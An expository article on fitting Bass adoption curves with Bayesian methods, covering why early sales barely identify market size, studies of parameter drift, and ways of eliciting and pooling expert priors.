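# Bayesian estimation of adoption curves from short series, with priors from experts and similar products

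## The Bass adoption curve and Bayesian updating

The number of people who have adopted a successful new product or technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off as fewer potential adopters remain. Forecasters fit mathematical versions of this curve to sales figures and extend them into the future. One way to fit the curve is Bayesian estimation, in which the forecaster uses probability distributions to express what experts or the histories of earlier products suggest about the curve, then revises those distributions as sales figures come in.

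The typical user of the method has two to five years of sales data, or none if the product has yet to launch. The firm must still make decisions, such as how large a factory to build, that depend on how many people will adopt and when. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) explain in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on the standard adoption curve, that a firm can estimate the curve well only after several observations of actual sales, and by then it has already made its critical investments.

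### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed the curve in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales data for eleven durables. It describes first purchases only, so replacements and second units fall outside it. It has three parameters. The market potential, m, is the number of people who will eventually adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so without regard to earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, is the strength with which earlier adopters draw in the rest. If N(t−1) people have adopted by the end of last year, the number of new adopters this year is

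n(t) = [p + q·N(t−1)/m] · [m − N(t−1)]

The right-hand bracket is the number of people who have not yet adopted. The left-hand bracket is the fraction of them who adopt during the year. It is the sum of a fixed part, p, and a part that grows with the share of the market that already has the product. Early on, this fraction usually grows faster than the number of remaining people shrinks, so sales rise. Later, the number of remaining people shrinks faster than the fraction grows, so sales fall.

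A version in continuous time gives a formula for the whole curve at once. Let F(t) be the share of m that has adopted by time t. Then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

To solve this equation, *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, moves everything containing F to one side and integrates. The result is [ln(p + qF) − ln(1 − F)]/(p + q) = t + c. Nobody has adopted at launch, so F(0) = 0, which fixes the constant c at ln(p)/(p + q). Solving for F yields

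F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

Cumulative adoption is m·F(t), an S-shaped curve when q is well above p. New adoptions per period trace a hump, and the top of the hump, the peak, comes at

t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

The market potential m does not appear in this expression, so doubling it doubles each year's sales without changing their timing. The coefficient p mainly affects the start of the curve. With q at 0.38, lowering p from 0.03 to 0.01 moves the peak from 6.2 years to 9.3, because imitation adds few sales until some people have bought. If p exceeds q, sales are highest at launch and decline from then on, a pattern that Lilien and colleagues associate with blockbuster films.

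More imitation (a higher q) usually brings the peak forward, but *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* shows that it delays the peak when q/p is below about 3.59. With p at 0.10, for example, raising q from 0.20 to 0.22 moves the peak from 2.3 years to almost 2.5. Sales in such a market start close to their maximum, and a small increase in q raises sales more in later years than in the first ones.

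### Innovators, imitators and the logistic curve

Setting p to zero removes the innovators and leaves the logistic curve, an older diffusion model that economists associate with Edwin Mansfield. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how quickly firms in four industries took up twelve important innovations. According to Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Mansfield assumed that the proportion of firms adopting in each period, among those that had not yet adopted, depended on how many firms already had, how profitable the innovation was and what it cost to install. He then approximated this relationship by dropping the higher-order terms, which gave a logistic curve. In Mansfield's data, it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, and profitability and capital cost typically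 accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed.

In the logistic model, new adoptions peak when exactly half the market has adopted, and the curve is symmetric around that point. In the Bass model, they peak at a share of (q − p)/(2q), which is always below half. The logistic model also sets p to zero, so nobody adopts unless someone already has, and the forecaster has to choose a number of initial adopters. In the Bass model, p produces the first adopters.

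The two coefficients take their names from Bass's behavioural explanation of the equation, in which some buyers act on their own and others follow. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2005), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, warn against reading this as two kinds of people. In the model, everyone who has not yet adopted is subject to both influences at all times except at launch, when there are no earlier adopters to imitate. We can call the very first buyers innovators only after they have bought.

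The coefficient q does not necessarily measure word of mouth. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, treat p as influence from outside the market, such as advertising, and q as any influence among consumers, including the status a purchase confers and the greater usefulness of a telephone when more people own one. They also report a rival school that explains the S-shape by differences among buyers. If incomes follow a log-normal distribution and the price keeps falling, successive groups can afford the product and growth is S-shaped without any imitation. For forecasting, it is safer to treat p and q as numbers that describe the shape of a curve than as measurements of consumer psychology, though an expert asked for "the coefficient of imitation" may not know that q can be read this way.

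### One curve, year by year

With p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and m = 100,000, first-year sales are 3% of 100,000, or 3,000, because nobody has adopted before. In the second year, 97,000 people remain and the fraction adopting is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414, so sales are 4,016. The table continues the calculation alongside the closed-form curve, with figures rounded to whole adopters.

| Year | New adopters, year-by-year formula | Cumulative | New adopters, closed form | Cumulative |
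|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,576 | 3,576 |
| 2 | 4,016 | 7,016 | 4,930 | 8,506 |
| 3 | 5,268 | 12,284 | 6,544 | 15,050 |
| 4 | 6,726 | 19,010 | 8,265 | 23,315 |
| 5 | 8,280 | 27,291 | 9,805 | 33,120 |
| 6 | 9,722 | 37,012 | 10,804 | 43,924 |
| 7 | 10,749 | 47,761 | 10,977 | 54,901 |
| 8 | 11,048 | 58,809 | 10,273 | 65,174 |
| 9 | 10,441 | 69,250 | 8,899 | 74,073 |
| 10 | 9,014 | 78,264 | 7,208 | 81,280 |

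Imitation quickly comes to account for most new adopters, with its share rising from 1,106 of 4,016 in year 2 to about 9,500 of 11,048 in year 8.

The continuous and year-by-year versions of the Bass curve put the peak in different years. In the continuous version, adoption peaks after ln(0.38/0.03)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, which falls in year 7. In the year-by-year version, it peaks in year 8, because the number of earlier adopters is held fixed from January to December. A person who buys in February therefore influences nobody until the following year, while in the continuous version the influence begins at once. The difference is harmless if the forecaster uses the same version to estimate p and q and to compute the forecast, but mixing the two will put the peak in the wrong year.

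### Bayes' rule applied to a curve

The usual way to fit such a curve is least squares: search for the values of p, q and m that make the sum of squared gaps between curve and sales as small as possible, and forecast from that single curve. Bayesian estimation keeps all plausible combinations of the three parameters and gives each a weight. Write θ for one such combination. Bayes' rule says how the weights should change when data arrive:

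Pr(θ | data) = Pr(data | θ) · Pr(θ) / Pr(data)

Pr(θ) is the prior, the probability the forecaster gives to a combination before using any data on the new product. A prior is informative if it is narrow enough to affect the result noticeably. Pr(data | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed sales if θ were the true combination. Pr(θ | data) is the posterior, the revised probability of θ given those sales. The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over all combinations, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. When another year of sales arrives, the current posterior becomes the new prior.

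The Bass equation gives one exact sales figure for each year, and real sales never match it, so to form a likelihood the forecaster has to assume how sales scatter around the curve. A common choice is a normally distributed error. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys versions that make each purchase a random event, with the Bass equation setting the rate. In the Poisson version, if expected sales for a year are 3,000, actual sales would typically differ from that by only about 55. Prices, stock shortages and the economy also affect sales, so assuming an error that small will often make the forecaster far too sure of the result.

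As an invented example, suppose only two curves are possible. The small market has m = 100,000 and p = 0.03, and the large one has m = 200,000 and p = 0.02. Both have q = 0.38. Based on their knowledge of the trade, the forecasters assign a prior probability of 0.4 to the small market and 0.6 to the large one. The year-by-year formula gives first-year sales of 3,000 in the small market and 4,000 in the large one, and the forecasters assume a normal error with a standard deviation of 500.

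First-year sales are 3,200. That is 0.4 standard deviations from the small-market figure and 1.6 from the large-market figure, where the bell curve is at 0.92 and 0.28 of its maximum height. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.37 and 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.17. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.69 for the small market and 0.31 for the large one. The prior favoured the large market, but after one year of sales the posterior fairly clearly favours the small one. In practice all three parameters can vary over a continuous range, and a few early sales figures distinguish the possibilities much less clearly.

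Suppose a company must decide whether a plant that can make 12,000 units a year is big enough. The small-market curve fits the data better and peaks at 11,048 units a year, so a forecaster who uses only the best-fitting curve will approve the plant. But the larger market, where sales peak at about 21,000 units a year, still has a posterior probability of 0.31. The predictive distribution is the spread of possible future sales, with each curve weighted by its posterior probability. A full version also includes the scatter of yearly sales around each curve.

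When the parameters are continuous, the forecaster usually estimates the predictive distribution by simulation. The forecaster draws several thousand combinations of p, q and m from the posterior, runs the adoption formula for each, and adds random error to produce a set of sales paths. A range that contains 90% of the paths in year 8 is a 90% credible interval for that year's sales. The interval is conditional on the prior and the model, so it may be badly off if the market does not follow a Bass curve.

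The mean of the predictive distribution need not match any single adoption curve. In the invented example, the average forecast for year 8 is about 13,800, which neither market would produce in that year. When the possible curves peak in different years, their average has a lower, broader peak than the curves themselves. The individual paths therefore show a planner more clearly than the average how bad the busiest year could get.

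Bayesian updating needs a prior, which has to come from outside the new product's own sales, either from experts or from analogues. Forecasters can ask people who know the product and its market, and turn their judgement into a probability distribution through a structured procedure called elicitation. Or they can use analogues, which are earlier products, technologies or markets with recorded adoption histories, and take the spread of p, q and m among them as a guide to the new case.

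## What a few early observations can show about the curve

The first few years of sales give fairly good estimates of p·m, which equals first-year sales, and of how fast sales are growing. But very different market sizes m are compatible with both, so forecasters need experts or analogues to help estimate m.

### Two markets with the same start

Curve A is the market from the earlier table, with p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and m = 100,000. Curve B has the same q, half the p and twice the m. The table shows both curves, calculated with the year-by-year formula.

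| Year | New adopters, curve A | New adopters, curve B | B above A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 4,016 | 4,078 | 2% |
| 3 | 5,268 | 5,488 | 4% |
| 4 | 6,726 | 7,287 | 8% |
| 5 | 8,280 | 9,497 | 15% |
| 8 | 11,048 | 17,525 | 59% |
| 10 | 9,014 | 20,516 | 128% |

Curve B's market is twice the size of curve A's, but their sales in year three differ by only 220 units. The forecasters in the earlier example assumed a yearly error with a standard deviation of 500, which would hide a gap of that size. Curve B later peaks in year 10 at 20,516 units, nearly twice curve A's peak. Lowering B's q to 0.365 makes the two curves even harder to tell apart early on, cutting the year-three gap to 2%.

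Multiplying out the two brackets of the Bass formula explains the resemblance:

n(t) = p·m + (q − p)·N(t−1) − (q/m)·N(t−1)²

The first term is 3,000 in both markets. The second produces the early growth, with a coefficient of 0.35 for A and 0.365 for B. The third reduces sales as the market fills up, and it is the term that distinguishes a small market from a large one. In year 3 it subtracts 187 units from A's sales and 95 from B's. In year 8 it subtracts about 8,700 from A's, but by then A's sales are at their peak.

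A forecaster with three years of sales has three equations for three unknowns and can solve them exactly. If sales lie exactly on curve A, the solution is m = 100,000. If third-year sales are 2% below the curve, m falls to 55,000. If they are 1% above it, a difference of 53 units, m rises to about 187,000. At 2% above, m is more than five million, and slightly beyond that the third term changes sign and the fitted market has no ceiling. Statisticians call this sensitivity to small changes in the data ill-conditioning. It occurs here because the data are too few for a model with this many parameters.

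### The smallest possible error in m

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, calculated how large the error in m must be for any unbiased method that uses only the product's own adoptions. An unbiased method is one whose estimates would average out to the true value if the same market could run many times over. They used a version of the Bass model in which people adopt one at a time, at random moments. Once k people have adopted, the waiting time until the next adoption follows an exponential distribution with rate

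λ(k) = (p·m + q·k)(1 − k/m)

which is the Bass equation's expected number of adoptions per unit of time. The forecaster sees the exact moment of each adoption up to the Kth, which is far better data than yearly totals.

The calculation rests on the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood responds to a change in a parameter. By a standard result, the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the Fisher information. A single exponential waiting time has information 1/λ² about its own rate λ. To convert this into information about m, multiply by the square of dλ/dm, which gives the square of the derivative of ln λ(k) with respect to m. Baek and colleagues assume that the forecaster already knows q and the product p·m, so m enters only through the factor (1 − k/m). The derivative of its logarithm is k/[m(m − k)]. The waiting times are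 independent, so their information adds up:

I(m) = Σ k² / [m²(m − k)²], summed over k from 1 to K

While K is small compared with m, the sum is close to K³/(3m⁴). (Baek and colleagues start the market with one adopter, which shifts k by one and makes no practical difference.) The standard error of m, as a fraction of m, is therefore at least about

√3 · m / K^(3/2)

The information grows with the cube of K, so the later half of the adopters seen so far supplies seven eighths of it. The error in the estimate of m is as large as m itself until K reaches the order of m^(2/3), which is 10,000 adopters when m is one million. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 67,000 adopters.

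When imitation drives adoption, a product can be about two-thirds of the way in time to its peak in new adoptions when only 1% of the market has adopted. Suppose adoption in a market of a million starts from one person and almost nobody adopts unprompted. The number of adopters at first doubles at a steady pace, reaching 10,000 after about 13 doublings. The peak comes at about half a million adopters, and because growth slows as the market fills, reaching it takes about as long as 20 early doublings. In general, the time to reach K adopters is about ln(K)/q and the time to the peak is about ln(m)/q, where m is the market size and q is the imitation coefficient, so m^(2/3) adopters arrive about two-thirds of the way to the peak.

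The threshold comes at a smaller fraction of the time to the peak when more people adopt without imitating anyone. Baek and colleagues let p/q shrink in proportion to m^(−α) as markets get larger. In the limit, the fraction is two-thirds if α is 1 or more and (α − 1/3)/α if α lies between 1/3 and 1. If α is smaller still, the fraction is zero, because innovators alone soon supply enough adopters. The formula describes a sequence of ever larger markets, so it applies only loosely to a single market. Curve A has α of about 0.22 and passes its threshold of 2,154 adopters within the first year. With p at 0.0001 instead of 0.03, α would be about 0.72 and the threshold would come a little over halfway to the peak. The two-thirds rule therefore applies to products that spread almost entirely by word of mouth, and not to household durables with a p like curve A's.

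Curve A's m is still hard to estimate. In the theorem, the only source of error is the random timing of individual purchases. By the end of year three, curve A has 12,284 adopters, and the bound on the error is about 12% of m. If yearly sales also scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 500, a similar calculation gives a standard error of about 120,000, which is larger than m. Both figures assume that the forecaster knows q and p·m, and having to estimate them too can only make the error in m larger.

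Learning q takes much less data than learning m, because q governs how quickly adoptions speed up as adopters accumulate, and that is visible long before the market begins to fill. Baek and colleagues built an estimator of q whose squared relative error falls roughly in proportion to 1/K when innovators are few and depends only logarithmically on m. The corresponding error for m is of order m²/K³. When innovators are more common, q takes more observations to learn, though still fewer than m. The product p·m is also easy to learn unless innovators are so rare that they hardly affect the forecast.

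The theorem's bound applies only to unbiased estimates. A posterior mean under an informative prior is biased towards a plausible value of m taken from outside the data, so the bound does not apply to it. If that value is close to the true m, the forecast can be accurate early on. Baek and colleagues draw the same conclusion about estimators that use outside information on m.

### Product reviews, flu seasons and COVID-19

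To test this on real data, Baek and colleagues used weekly review counts as a stand-in for sales of 100 electronics products on Amazon, each with more than four years of reviews. They estimated all three Bass parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed counts most probable, and repeated this as the series grew. The average squared error in m stayed above the theoretical floor and, once errors were small, changed in proportion to it. They measured error against the model's estimate from the full series, so the test shows how long that estimate takes to settle but would not reveal an error that persisted to the end.

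Their other tests use the SIR model of epidemics, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover. It resembles the Bass model, with infected people in place of adopters, but they stop spreading the disease when they recover, and nobody catches it without contact. The counterpart of m is the region's population multiplied by the share of infections that are recorded. That share is unknown early in an epidemic. Baek and colleagues derived a two-thirds result for this model too, without any condition on the rate of innovation, since the model has no innovators.

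They applied it to flu-like illness in ten US regions from 2010 to 2019, 100 regional seasons in all, and forecast the largest number of people infected at once. The median season peaked in week 20. At 66% of the time to the peak, about half the forecasts were wrong by more than 50%, and at the peak itself about 40% still were. When they fixed m at the value estimated from the complete season, only about a tenth of the forecasts at the 66% mark were wrong by more than 50%. Forecasters can't know that value in time, but the comparison identifies m as the main source of the error.

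For COVID-19 they built a forecaster that tried to obtain a usable m in time. The epidemic reached different parts of the United States at different dates, so some regions had passed their peak while others were still near the start. The method worked in two stages:

1. It picked out the regions where daily new infections had fallen below a set fraction of their earlier maximum. For these it estimated m, and it related the results to features of each region such as age, family size, poverty and the prevalence of heart disease.
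2. It used that relationship to assign a value of m to every other region, then estimated the remaining parameters for all regions from their own case counts.

In effect, the regions past their peak served as analogues for the rest. Baek and colleagues compared the two-stage method with plain maximum likelihood and with an idealised version that took m from future data. They scored forecasts of total infections by 21 May 2020 and of the highest daily number. The idealised version had low errors even when it used only the earliest data. The two-stage method was much more accurate than maximum likelihood when the target date was far off, and about as accurate close to it. The scores cover only regions that had peaked by 21 May, so they do not show how the method performed where the epidemic ran on for longer. A value of m borrowed from early-peaking regions would be most likely to fail in those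 places.

### Estimates that drift as data arrive

Marketing researchers knew about this problem long before there was a theorem. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (Vartanova, Selling and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 1980 and 1986 for the point that partial early data do not pin down the parameters of a Bass curve. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) measured the errors in least-squares estimates by refitting the curve to twelve innovations as each series grew longer. On average, when cumulative adoption rose by 10%, the estimate of the ceiling m rose by about 5%, q fell by 10% and p rose by 15%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted, so growth seemed nearly over whenever the forecaster made the estimate.

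To test whether the drift meant that the Bass model was wrong for these products, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the model itself and found drift of about the same size. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimates of m and p could each be 20% too low and the estimate of q 30% too high. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, there were fewer observations, or the last observation was further from the ceiling.

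Errors of that size would be hard to notice at first for curve A. The continuous formula would put the peak at 5.8 years instead of 6.2, and peak sales at about 10,900 a year instead of 11,100. The forecast would go badly wrong only after the peak, when sales would fall more slowly than predicted. It would leave out a fifth of the eventual buyers.

Bemmaor and Lee (2001), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, also refitted the Bass model to twelve data sets as observations accumulated. The table covers four of these data sets. The market estimate is the share of the population that will eventually adopt, so m is proportional to it.

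| Product | Observations used | Estimated market share | Estimated q | Actual peak (period) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners (half-yearly) | 11, then 18 | 0.295, then 0.409 | 0.622, then 0.367 | 9 |
| Clothes dryers (yearly) | 25, then 29 | 0.229, then 0.278 | 0.430, then 0.345 | 21 |
| Air conditioners (yearly) | 32, then 35 | 0.286, then 0.225 | 0.274, then 0.370 | 31 |
| Ultrasound (yearly) | 11, then 14 | 1.000, then 0.801 | 0.504, then 0.621 | 10.5 |

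Even the shorter series for each product ran past the peak, but the estimates still changed a lot as observations were added. For CT scanners, the estimated market size, m, grew by 39% between the 11th observation and the 18th. The predicted peak moved much less, from period 8.8 to 9.8, and the actual peak was in period 9. With a series that extends past the peak, it can therefore be possible to estimate the timing of the peak fairly well while m remains uncertain.

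The direction of the drift also varies, upwards for CT scanners and dryers and downwards for air conditioners and ultrasound. Bemmaor and Lee attribute the direction to skew in the data. If adoption has a longer right-hand tail than the Bass curve allows, estimates of market size, m, fall and estimates of q rise as observations accumulate, and if the skew is to the left, they move the other way. A forecaster with data from only the early years cannot see the tail, and so cannot safely correct for the average bias by raising m by a fixed percentage.

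A more flexible curve has more parameters, which makes ill-conditioning worse. Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations and found that the drift became larger. Bemmaor and Lee used a generalisation of the Bass model that allows for skew. On the real data sets, its mean absolute error was 4.65 against 5.05 for the Bass model in forecasts one period ahead, but 7.51 against 6.43 at three periods ahead. CT scanners had by far the largest errors and dominate both averages, so the size of the difference means little. Still, the extra flexibility did not improve the long-range forecasts used to decide the size of a factory.

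According to Baek and colleagues, no unbiased correction can remove this instability, because the data do not contain the information needed. Forecasters had mostly treated it as a fault in the estimation method and proposed corrections.

Short series sometimes give good forecasts. Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023), in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, quote Frank Bass's recollection of forecasting colour television sales in 1966 from three years of data. He predicted a peak of 6.7 million sets in 1968. Sales did peak that year, slightly below his figure, while the industry had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes. This is a single success, which Bass recalled almost four decades later. The peak also came only two years after his last observation, so the slowdown may already have been visible in the data. Krishnan and colleagues warn that managers usually have five to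 ten early observations, and that noise in so few points can seriously distort the predicted peak date.

### Nine yearly observations of business AI use

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, modelled the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out whole workflows, in five US metropolitan regions. They used a logistic curve with a ceiling, a midpoint and a growth rate k, which equals q when p is zero. As one check on their choice of k, they fitted the curve to nine yearly figures, from 2017 to 2025, from McKinsey's survey of AI use in businesses. The fit gave k = 0.25 and accounted for 70% of the variation. They still set k at 0.85 for the San Francisco Bay Area, arguing that the survey covers every kind of AI and that agents should spread faster. They took their upper bound on k, about 2.1, from a Gartner projection that the share of business applications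 with built-in agents would rise from under 5% to 40% in a year.

These values of k imply very different adoption times. A logistic curve takes about 4.4/k years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is nearly 18 years at k = 0.25, about five at 0.85 and about two at 2.1. Gupta and Kumar's projections therefore depend heavily on k. They estimate the share of 236 occupations that will cross their threshold for moderate risk of displacement in the Bay Area by 2027. With the ceiling and midpoint unchanged, that share is 2.5% at k = 0.40, 70.8% at 0.85 and 87.3% at 1.20.

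They also fitted the curve to a much longer series of 373 weekly figures, from 2019 to 2026, for the AI-related share of US job advertisements on Indeed. This fit was worse, accounting for 39% of the variation, and gave k = 0.13 with a midpoint in 2030. Job advertisements measure demand for AI workers, which may follow a different path from the use of agents. But the result is also consistent with the arithmetic of curves A and B, where the forecaster learns m only from the part of the curve where growth slows. Hundreds of weekly figures from before the midpoint add points to the early part of the curve, where markets of very different sizes look alike.

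## Turning expert judgement into a prior

A few years of sales leave the market potential m almost undetermined, so a forecast of m depends mostly on the prior. That prior can come from people who know the product and its buyers, but they do not think in terms of p and q, and they are usually too sure of their estimates. Elicitation procedures try to address both problems.

### Questions an expert can answer

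A doctor can picture how many hospitals will eventually buy a device, but not the coefficient of imitation, q, which has meaning only inside its model. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that this is true of many parameters in the social sciences, whereas the weight of a star means something whatever model an astronomer uses. The coefficient p is easier to grasp because it is roughly the share of eventual adopters who buy in the first year. But Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise against asking for ratios when the expert normally thinks about the quantities behind them.

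The forecaster can ask instead for the number of eventual adopters, the number in the first year, and the year in which new adoptions peak. The first answer is m itself. The other two determine p and q. Suppose an expert expects 140 eventual buyers, five of them in the first year, and a peak after 6.3 years. In the closed-form Bass curve, p and q must then satisfy

F(1) = 5/140 and ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 6.3

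Neither p nor q can be isolated algebraically, so a computer searches for the pair that fits, which here is p = 0.030 and q = 0.37.

Some sets of answers fit no Bass curve. If 3.6% of the market buys in the first year, strong imitation brings an early peak. Weaker imitation can delay the peak, but only until about eight years after launch. An expert who expects 3.6% in the first year and a peak in year ten has described something the model can't produce, and won't know it unless the forecaster draws the curve and shows it to them.

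### Three obstetricians and a screening device

*Estimating future health technology diffusion using expert beliefs* (Grimm, Stevens and Dixon, 2018) uses these three questions to build a prior for a device, then still in development, that helps predict preterm birth. England had 231 obstetric units, and most would be expected to buy more than one device. The experts were three obstetricians from different parts of the country, none with a conflict of interest. Each had a separate face-to-face interview, planned to last about an hour and a half.

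The interview began with practice on a quantity that the interviewer could check, the number of preterm births in England (42,000 in 2011–12). For each real question the expert then went through the same steps:

1. Give a range so wide that a value outside it is extremely unlikely.
2. Give the median, the number that the true value is as likely to exceed as to fall below.
3. Give the two tertiles, which divide the range into three parts that the expert thinks equally likely.
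4. Look at a histogram of the three parts and at a smooth distribution fitted to them, and change the numbers if the picture looks wrong.
5. Explain the reasons.

Grimm and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, which allow only positive values and can have a long right-hand tail. They pooled the three experts' distributions with equal weights, drew 1,000 random sets of answers from the result, and used a spreadsheet solver to find p and q for each set. The table shows the mean answers, with 95% intervals in brackets, for the evidence available at the time.

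| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual purchases, m | 54 (10–150) | 159 (30–230) | 204 (30–410) | 140 (39–304) |
| First-year purchases | 2.3 (0–5) | 5.7 (2–15) | 7.1 (2–10) | 5.0 (1.8–9.7) |
| Years to the peak | 5.1 (3–8) | 9.9 (7–13) | 3.5 (2–6) | 6.3 (3.9–9.1) |

The resulting mean for p was 0.031, with a 95% credible interval from 0.005 to 0.083, and for q it was 0.472, from 0.2 to 0.806. The mean curve reaches 87 devices after six years and 131 after ten. Grimm and colleagues quote a 1990 meta-analysis in which p ranged up to 0.033 across many industries, so the obstetricians expected a fairly quick start for a small market. They thought the first buyers would mainly be hospitals that had helped to develop the device or held research grants for it.

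The experts' estimates of m differed by a factor of nearly four. Expert 1 found the device's accuracy unconvincing. Expert 3 thought the health service's resistance to innovation would limit the total, but expected the device to spread quickly within that limit. Early sales would do little to settle this disagreement, so the forecast of the eventual market would still depend on which obstetrician's estimate was used.

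The interviews also covered a scenario in which new research had confirmed the device's accuracy. The pooled estimate of first-year purchases doubled to 10.5 because expert 3 raised their estimate from 7.1 to 23.7. The other two experts did not change theirs.

Grimm and colleagues built a prior but had no sales data to update it with, and they left the comparison with other forecasting methods to later research. Their study shows that busy clinicians can answer the questions, but not whether their answers were good.

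### Problems in the conversion

The obstetricians answered each question separately, and the simulation drew the three answers as if they were independent, which they probably are not. If hospitals are keener than an expert expected, the expert has probably underestimated both m and first-year purchases. Independent draws therefore include combinations that no expert would defend, such as a tiny market with many first-year purchases and a late peak. Even Expert 2's mean answers are an impossible combination, with 3.6% of the market buying in the first year and a peak after 9.9 years. In such cases the solver returns the curve that minimises a sum of squared errors in devices and in years, so the result depends on the units unless the analyst rescales the terms.

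Other draws produce curves that oscillate. In the year-by-year Bass formula, the fraction of remaining people who adopt in a year can exceed one if p + q is above one. With m = 100, p = 0.05 and q = 1.4, cumulative adoption is 76 after four years, 103 after five and 99 after six, so it exceeds the market ceiling and then falls, which is impossible. This happens when a draw combines few first-year purchases with an early peak, which requires a large q. Grimm and colleagues avoided the problem by switching to a discrete version of the model by Satoh, which rises smoothly to m. They acknowledge that this version, together with the independent questions, may have introduced a bias that they could not measure. Anyone who reuses their p and q should also use Satoh's formula, since the same values put the peak after 4.9 years there and after 5.4 in the continuous Bass curve.

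Although the answers were drawn independently, the converted parameters are not independent, because a given number of first-year purchases requires a larger p when m is smaller. The prior should therefore keep the p, q and m from each of the 1,000 draws together. Grimm and colleagues illustrated the uncertainty by running the curve with the interval ends of the three parameters. Taking all three lower ends gives p·m = 0.005 × 39, or 0.2 purchases in the first year, and taking all three upper ends gives about 25. The experts' pooled interval for first-year purchases was 1.8 to 9.7. Plotting the 1,000 curves would have given a band that agrees with the experts' answers.

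There is also something odd about the pooled peak year. Equal-weight pooling normally means averaging the experts' probability distributions:

f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + w₃f₃(θ), with each weight equal to 1/3

The variance of such a mixture is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. The three means for the peak were 5.1, 9.9 and 3.5 years. Their standard deviation is 2.7, so the mixture's must be at least that large. The published figure is 1.34, and two of the three means lie outside the published interval of 3.9 to 9.1 years. Averaging the ends of the experts' intervals gives nearly the same interval, 4 to 9. This method leaves out the disagreement between experts, so the resulting prior on the timing of the peak will be too narrow.

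Another risk is anchoring, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just given. This is one reason to ask for the extremes of the range before the median. Grimm and colleagues asked about the scenario with new research immediately after the original one. They considered this harmless because the second scenario built on the first, but they recommend separating the sessions when scenarios are independent.

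They also acknowledge that three experts may be too few, citing later advice to use between six and twelve. Adding experts helps less than one might expect because they read the same journals and make similar mistakes. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a review in which 93% of elicitation studies had correlations of 0.67 or more between experts' errors. If all the errors have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.67, averaging three experts reduces the variance to 78% of one expert's, and averaging twelve reduces it only to 70%.

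### Combining several experts

Weighting the experts equally is simple and keeps every expert's view, but the pooled prior can have two humps when they disagree sharply. Williams and colleagues found this in an elicitation for a clinical trial in motor neurone disease, where the equal-weight prior for one probability favoured values near 0.8 and near 1 but gave little weight to 0.9, which no single expert would believe. For an adoption forecast, though, two humps may be realistic, because the product could become either niche or standard, with little chance of anything in between.

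The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, replaces the arithmetic with a discussion. Each expert first gives individual judgements. A facilitator then shows all the distributions to the group, the experts explain their reasons, and they agree on one distribution. If they can't, the facilitator asks them to describe what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. (Grimm and colleagues used SHELF's software and interview forms but interviewed the obstetricians separately, so they had no group stage.)

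Roger Cooke's classical model weights the experts by their record. The experts answer a set of seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will, and for each they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. Write p₁ to p₄ for these expected shares and s₁ to s₄ for the shares actually observed over M questions. The statistic

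2M · Σ sₗ ln(sₗ/pₗ)

is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the calibration score is the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed. With ten questions, an expert with one true value in each tail and four in each middle range scores 0.83, the highest score possible. An expert with three in each tail and two in each middle range scores about 0.002.

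A second score measures how informative the expert is, by how far the stated distribution is from a flat one over the plausible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose stated percentiles are 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and one whose percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration varies much more between experts than informativeness does, so it largely determines the weights, and an expert can't gain much by giving confident but wrong answers.

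Williams and colleagues tried all three methods on the same three neurologists, who answered ten seed questions about motor neurone disease, first individually and later in a SHELF meeting. The analysts computed the classical weights for each question from the answers to the other nine.

| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
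|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
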